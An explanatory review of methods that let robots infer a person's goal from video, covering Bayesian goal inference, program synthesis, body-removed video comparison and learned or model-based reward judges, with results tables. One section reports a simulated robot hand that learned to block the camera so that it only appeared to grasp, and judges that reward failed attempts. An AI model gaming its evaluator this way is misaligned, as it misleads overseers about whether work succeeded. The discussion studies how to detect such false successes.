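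The software tracks each object's position and orientation and divides the video into segments in which one object moves. For each segment, it lists the facts that became true, such as "the cracker box is in storage". It also checks whether moving the object cleared a path for a later movement. If the move did both, the software scores each explanation $g$ with

$$P(\xi_{s \to q} \mid g) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{s \to q}) - C(\xi^*_{q \to g})\right)}{\exp\left(-C(\xi^*_{s \to g})\right)}$$

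Here $\xi_{s \to q}$ is the object's path from its start $s$ to its end $q$, $C$ is the cost of a path, and an asterisk marks the lowest-cost path the planner can find. An explanation scores well if the person's path has a cost only slightly higher than that of the lowest-cost way to achieve $g$.

Suppose each 10 cm of movement costs 1. The storage area begins 40 cm from the cracker box, but the bowl can get past once the box has moved 10 cm. If the person moves the box 40 cm, "in storage" scores $e^0 = 1$ and "out of the way" scores $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. If the distances are swapped, so that the storage area begins after 10 cm but the box blocks the bowl until it has moved 40 cm, the scores swap too, and the software treats the box ending up in storage as a side effect.

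In both cases the box's final state fits both explanations, so the effort of the person's actual path cancels out of the comparison. With equal priors, the formula always favours the result that takes more effort. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can miss a real preference. In the second case, a person who also wanted the crackers put away would move the box in the same way, and the software would leave that wish out of the goal.

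Huang and colleagues collected 96 videos of 24 tasks. In each task, an object blocked one of the steps, and in half of the tasks the object's new position was part of the goal. Precision in the table is the share of predicted goal facts that the person intended, and recall is the share of intended facts that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Exact goal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
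| Everything true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Every fact achieved along the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Best method learned from examples | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Path costs, ignoring blocked paths | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Complete method | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

The last frame never gave the exact goal because too many irrelevant things were true in it. The complete method did much better, but it sometimes discarded facts the person intended, missing 9% of them compared with 4% for the method that kept every fact achieved.

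The 47% measures goal recognition, not robot performance, and the researchers excluded videos in which the tracker lost the objects for long periods. They also showed a real robot arm using a goal inferred from a video. In the video, a person moved a sugar box out of the way before cooking tinned meat. The robot cooked the meat in another kitchen and left the box alone because it wasn't blocking anything there. Copying the person's motion would prevent this kind of adaptation, but the paper gives no success rate for the robot.

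### Searching for an explanation

*Motion Reasoning* can only choose from facts that its designers listed in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses short Python programs instead. Each program takes a description of the objects in a scene and gives a planner the goals, their order and any constraints. One example is a program for putting utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. It finds the utensils in the scene, so it also works with ones that weren't in the demonstration.

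The system estimates the probability of a program $E$ after $K$ demonstrations:

$$P(E \mid \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K) \propto P(E) \times P(\tau_1 \mid x_1, E) \times \cdots \times P(\tau_K \mid x_K, E)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is what happened in demonstration $k$, and $x_k$ is its starting scene. Nobody can list every possible program, so a vision-language model proposes some based on what it has learned about what people usually want. A planner then estimates how well each program explains the demonstrations. The vision-language model uses these scores and a description of what went wrong to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

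To score a program, the planner first checks that the demonstration satisfies the program's goal. It then generates other plans for the same goal, because a detour suggests an intermediate goal only if the person could have taken a more direct route. A program also scores higher if it accounts for details that would otherwise be coincidences. Suppose a mug stays upright on its way to a coaster, and only 5% of the efficient ways of moving it there would keep it upright. The demonstration is then about 20 times as likely under a program that requires the mug to stay upright as under one that doesn't. Three such demonstrations would raise the factor to about 8,000.

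That calculation depends on whose body the 5% describes. A robot arm may be able to tip a mug with no extra effort, while a person carrying one by its handle keeps it upright almost automatically. Zandonati and colleagues avoid this problem because a person steered the robot through each demonstration, so the demonstrator and the learner had the same body. With human video, their planner would also need a model of the human arm.

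They first tested the system on a simulated table with 2D shapes. The comparison below uses the same kind of programs without the planner's scoring. Success means the inferred program did the right thing in a new scene.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Without planner scoring | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 18.7% | 30.4% |
| Spatial | 3 | 22.4% | 58.9% |
| With conditions, counting or filtering | 3 | 14.5% | 24.0% |

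These tasks are difficult for people too. With three demonstrations, the system identified the intended task more often than people did with one.

On a real robot, the system inferred a correct program in 75% of trials, succeeding on the same three of four tasks whether it had one demonstration or three. Success in new scenes rose from 42% to 57% with the extra demonstrations, and fell to 10% without the planner's scoring. The researchers planned the robot's movements in digital reconstructions of real scenes, so these percentages don't account for dropped objects. When the robot carried out the plans, missed grasps and dropped objects were the main cause of further failures.

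The planner's first check also rules out any goal that the demonstration didn't achieve. The system therefore couldn't do what Meltzoff's infants did, because the check would eliminate a program for pulling the dumbbell apart once the adult's hand slipped. *Motion Reasoning* has the same limitation, since it considers only facts that became true.

### Comparing results with the bodies removed

A robot can also learn from the result in the video without reasoning about the person's intentions. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) presents WHIRL, a method that compares videos of the human and the robot after removing both bodies from the footage.

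WHIRL starts by estimating where the person's hand touched the object, where it went and where it let go. The robot tries many variations on that motion and films each attempt. An inpainting network then removes the person from the human video and the robot from its own video. Another network, trained to recognise actions, converts each edited video into a list of numbers, and the cost of an attempt is the distance between the two lists:

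$$\text{cost}(R) = \lVert \Phi(V) - \Phi(R) \rVert_2$$

Here $V$ is the human video, $R$ is the robot's video, and $\Phi$ removes the body and converts the video to numbers. If the person shuts the drawer with her hip, a robot that shuts it with a gripper can get a good score, because $\Phi$ removes both the hip and the gripper. The software fits a policy to the ten best attempts, generates new variations from it, and repeats. A second policy looks for actions that visibly change the scene, which keeps the robot from settling on attempts that never touch the drawer.

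After training, the robot opened and closed drawers in 83% of attempts and doors in 92%, up from 43% and 40% with the motion taken directly from the video. When the researchers left the bodies in the pictures, the success rates were only 47% and 53%. They think the network's output then depended too much on who was acting and too little on the result, so the software didn't select the best attempts.

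The score was also noisy. On average, successful drawer attempts scored much closer to the human video than partial successes, which included opening the wrong drawer, but even the successful attempts were some distance from it. *VIEW* (2024) had to rebuild WHIRL because its code wasn't public. In the rebuilt version, the inpainting program often left parts of the robot in the picture, even after further training on 400 images of it. Many attempts received similar scores, and the robot often settled on positions far from the object. A better implementation might have avoided this, but the result shows how much the method depends on clean inpainting.

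X-Sim, by contrast, bases its reward on tracked object positions, so leftover pixels don't affect it, though it does need scans of the objects.

### Measuring progress towards the goal

WHIRL scores an attempt after it ends. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to score every moment of an attempt, which gives a robot more guidance while it learns. Its example is putting five pens in a cup. A person scoops up all five at once, while a gripper moves them one at a time. The two videos look different, but both show progress from no pens in the cup to five.

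The network $\phi$ converts each image into 32 numbers and learns with temporal cycle consistency, the method Vid2Robot later used to match stages of a task. After this training, images from similar stages have similar numbers, whichever body appears in them. The goal $g$ is the average of the numbers for the final frames of all the demonstrations. The reward for an image $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert_2^2$$

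where $\kappa$ is roughly the average distance from the first frame of a demonstration to the goal. The reward is therefore about −1 at the start of a typical attempt and rises towards zero near the goal.

Zakka and colleagues tested this in a 2D simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a marked area. The agent's body was either a stick, in one of three lengths, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all three pieces at once, while the short stick and the gripper often had to move pieces separately. In each test, the network learned from three of the bodies and supplied rewards to the fourth. The fourth learned faster with these rewards than with the other learned rewards, and sometimes faster than with the true reward, which arrives only at the end of an attempt.

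The researchers also trained the XIRL network on real videos of people pushing an object, then used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm needed less practice than with an earlier method that relied on human-labelled pairs of images. The paper shows these results as learning curves without giving final success rates, and no real robot learned a task with XIRL.

XIRL also needs every demonstration to succeed, because it takes its goal from the final frames. If it learned from videos of Meltzoff's adult, who tries and fails to pull a dumbbell apart, its goal would be an intact dumbbell.

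### What replaced XIRL

*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor and works on real robots. It uses human videos to train a value model, which estimates how close a scene is to success, and a dynamics model, which predicts what an action will do. It then adapts both using the robot's own successful and failed attempts. When the robot gets into a bad but recoverable state, the software samples possible corrections, predicts where each would lead and adds the one with the highest value to the policy's training data.

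Success across seven tasks, such as wiping a table and taking a drink out of a microwave, rose from 40% to 81%. On five of the tasks, the system averaged 85.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which ran without the human corrections it normally uses. The same correction process raised π0.5's success rate from 62.7% to 88.0%. These gains come from the policy, dynamics and value models together, so they don't measure how accurate the value model is by itself.

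Other researchers use a general vision-language model as the judge. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a written task and a video of the robot's attempt, and asks for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). This requires language as well as video, but no new network for each task. It may also handle changed objects better than XIRL. If the task is "fill the cup", the judge can accept a cup filled at a tap, even though the scene wouldn't look much like the final frame of a video with a teapot.

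*TOPReward* (2026) gets a score from the probabilities that such a model assigns to possible next words, which it uses as evidence that the robot has completed the task. An earlier method, GVL, instead shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to write how much progress each one shows. That requires the model to follow instructions and handle numbers well, which are different skills from understanding the video.

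### When a failed attempt looks like success

A reward based on images can be high when the robot only appears to have succeeded. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to move between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. People judged its behaviour from short clips. A network could similarly give a high reward when a drawer stops a centimetre short.

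False successes are especially harmful when a robot is beginning to learn. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the judge accepts every success but also one failure in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 50 successes and 95 failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. Reinforcement learning will then make those failures more common if they are easier to produce than successes.

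Lee and colleagues measured how much a judge's accuracy suffers when its training data contains too few failures. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot". They trained the same model with and without these examples and measured how far its scores were from the correct ones.

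| Training data | Average error, all tests | Average error, one familiar type of robot |
|---|---|---|
| All negative examples | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any added negative examples | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Real failures on one type of robot were enough to teach the model to judge that robot, but not the others. For most of the others, the training data without added negatives contained only perfect scores, so the model probably scored many failed or unfinished attempts too highly. The average error can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether each score was too high or too low.

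The average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. RoboReward 8B, the best of the 22 models its developers compared, had an average error of 0.665. A judge would have almost the same average error if it gave 5 instead of 1 to one attempt in six and scored the rest perfectly, and so would a judge that was one point off on two thirds of attempts. The first judge would be much worse for training a robot, because it would regularly reward complete failures.

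The researchers therefore also trained a real robot with different judges. Each result below comes from 20 trials.

| Judge during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

All three judges trained the same policy for the same number of steps. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, the robot barely improved at moving the monkey. The model's average error in the earlier comparison was 0.906, only about a quarter of a point worse than RoboReward 8B's. This is good evidence that small differences in average accuracy can matter a lot, although 20 trials on two tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may judge better.

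*D&A* (2026) identifies one reason for false successes. Some methods ask a model to rank the frames of a video by progress. One frame must rank highest even if the robot never touched the object, and the model may treat that frame as success. *D&A* has the model write down what success would look like before it scores anything, then compare the attempt with that definition instead of with other frames in the same video. The paper reports that this matches or beats specially trained judges, without training on robot data.

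A better definition of the goal doesn't help if the camera can't show whether the robot met it. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) have a robot grasp and lock onto a box by pressing hard enough to compress springs. Their system learns the expected forces as well as positions, so it can detect unexpected forces during the task. It learns them from demonstrations on the robot itself, not from human video.

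### More demonstrations, language and questions

Judging the outcome more accurately won't help a robot that has inferred the wrong goal. In the drawer example, the probabilities of the two goals add up to one even if neither goal is right. The person may have wanted to clear a path to the door. Shutting the drawer would satisfy her that day, but in another kitchen the robot would shut the drawer and leave a chair in the way. The robot can't fix this with more calculation unless it adds her real goal to its list.

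Additional demonstrations help most when they change the situation. After one video in which the person shuts the drawer with her hip while her hands are free, the goal "drawer shut" has a probability of 0.32. A second video in which she uses her hip with her hands full would lower it only to 0.29, because she would probably do so under either goal. If she uses a free hand instead, and a person demonstrating the hip method would do this only 5% of the time, the probability would rise to 0.90. The person making the videos should vary whatever might explain her choice of method.

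Language can settle the question faster. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed infants aged 14 to 18 months an adult who said "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others. The infants copied the actions marked as deliberate almost twice as often as those marked as accidental. A person filming a robot demonstration could likewise say "I'm only using my hip because my hands are full". This would prevent a misunderstanding that might otherwise take several videos to correct.

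A short instruction can leave out the same preference that an outcome score leaves out. If the written task is "shut the drawer", a judge such as RoboReward has no basis for scoring one way of shutting it above another. Stating the purpose isn't always enough either. π0.5's success on the real robot still fell at L3, even though its captions included the purpose.

The robot could also ask the person, which is most useful when it keeps several explanations and their probabilities instead of only the best one. Suppose acting on the wrong goal wastes five minutes and asking a question takes one. If the person's hands were full, the more likely goal has a 12% chance of being wrong, so acting on it would waste 0.6 minutes on average, and the robot should go ahead. If their hands were free, the chance is 32% and the average waste is 1.6 minutes, so the robot should ask whether the hip matters.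 An open question such as "What were you trying to do?" could also reveal a goal that wasn't on the robot's list.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* already calculates the probabilities that such a robot would need, but it uses only the best program. Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to make teaching interactive, but they haven't tested this.
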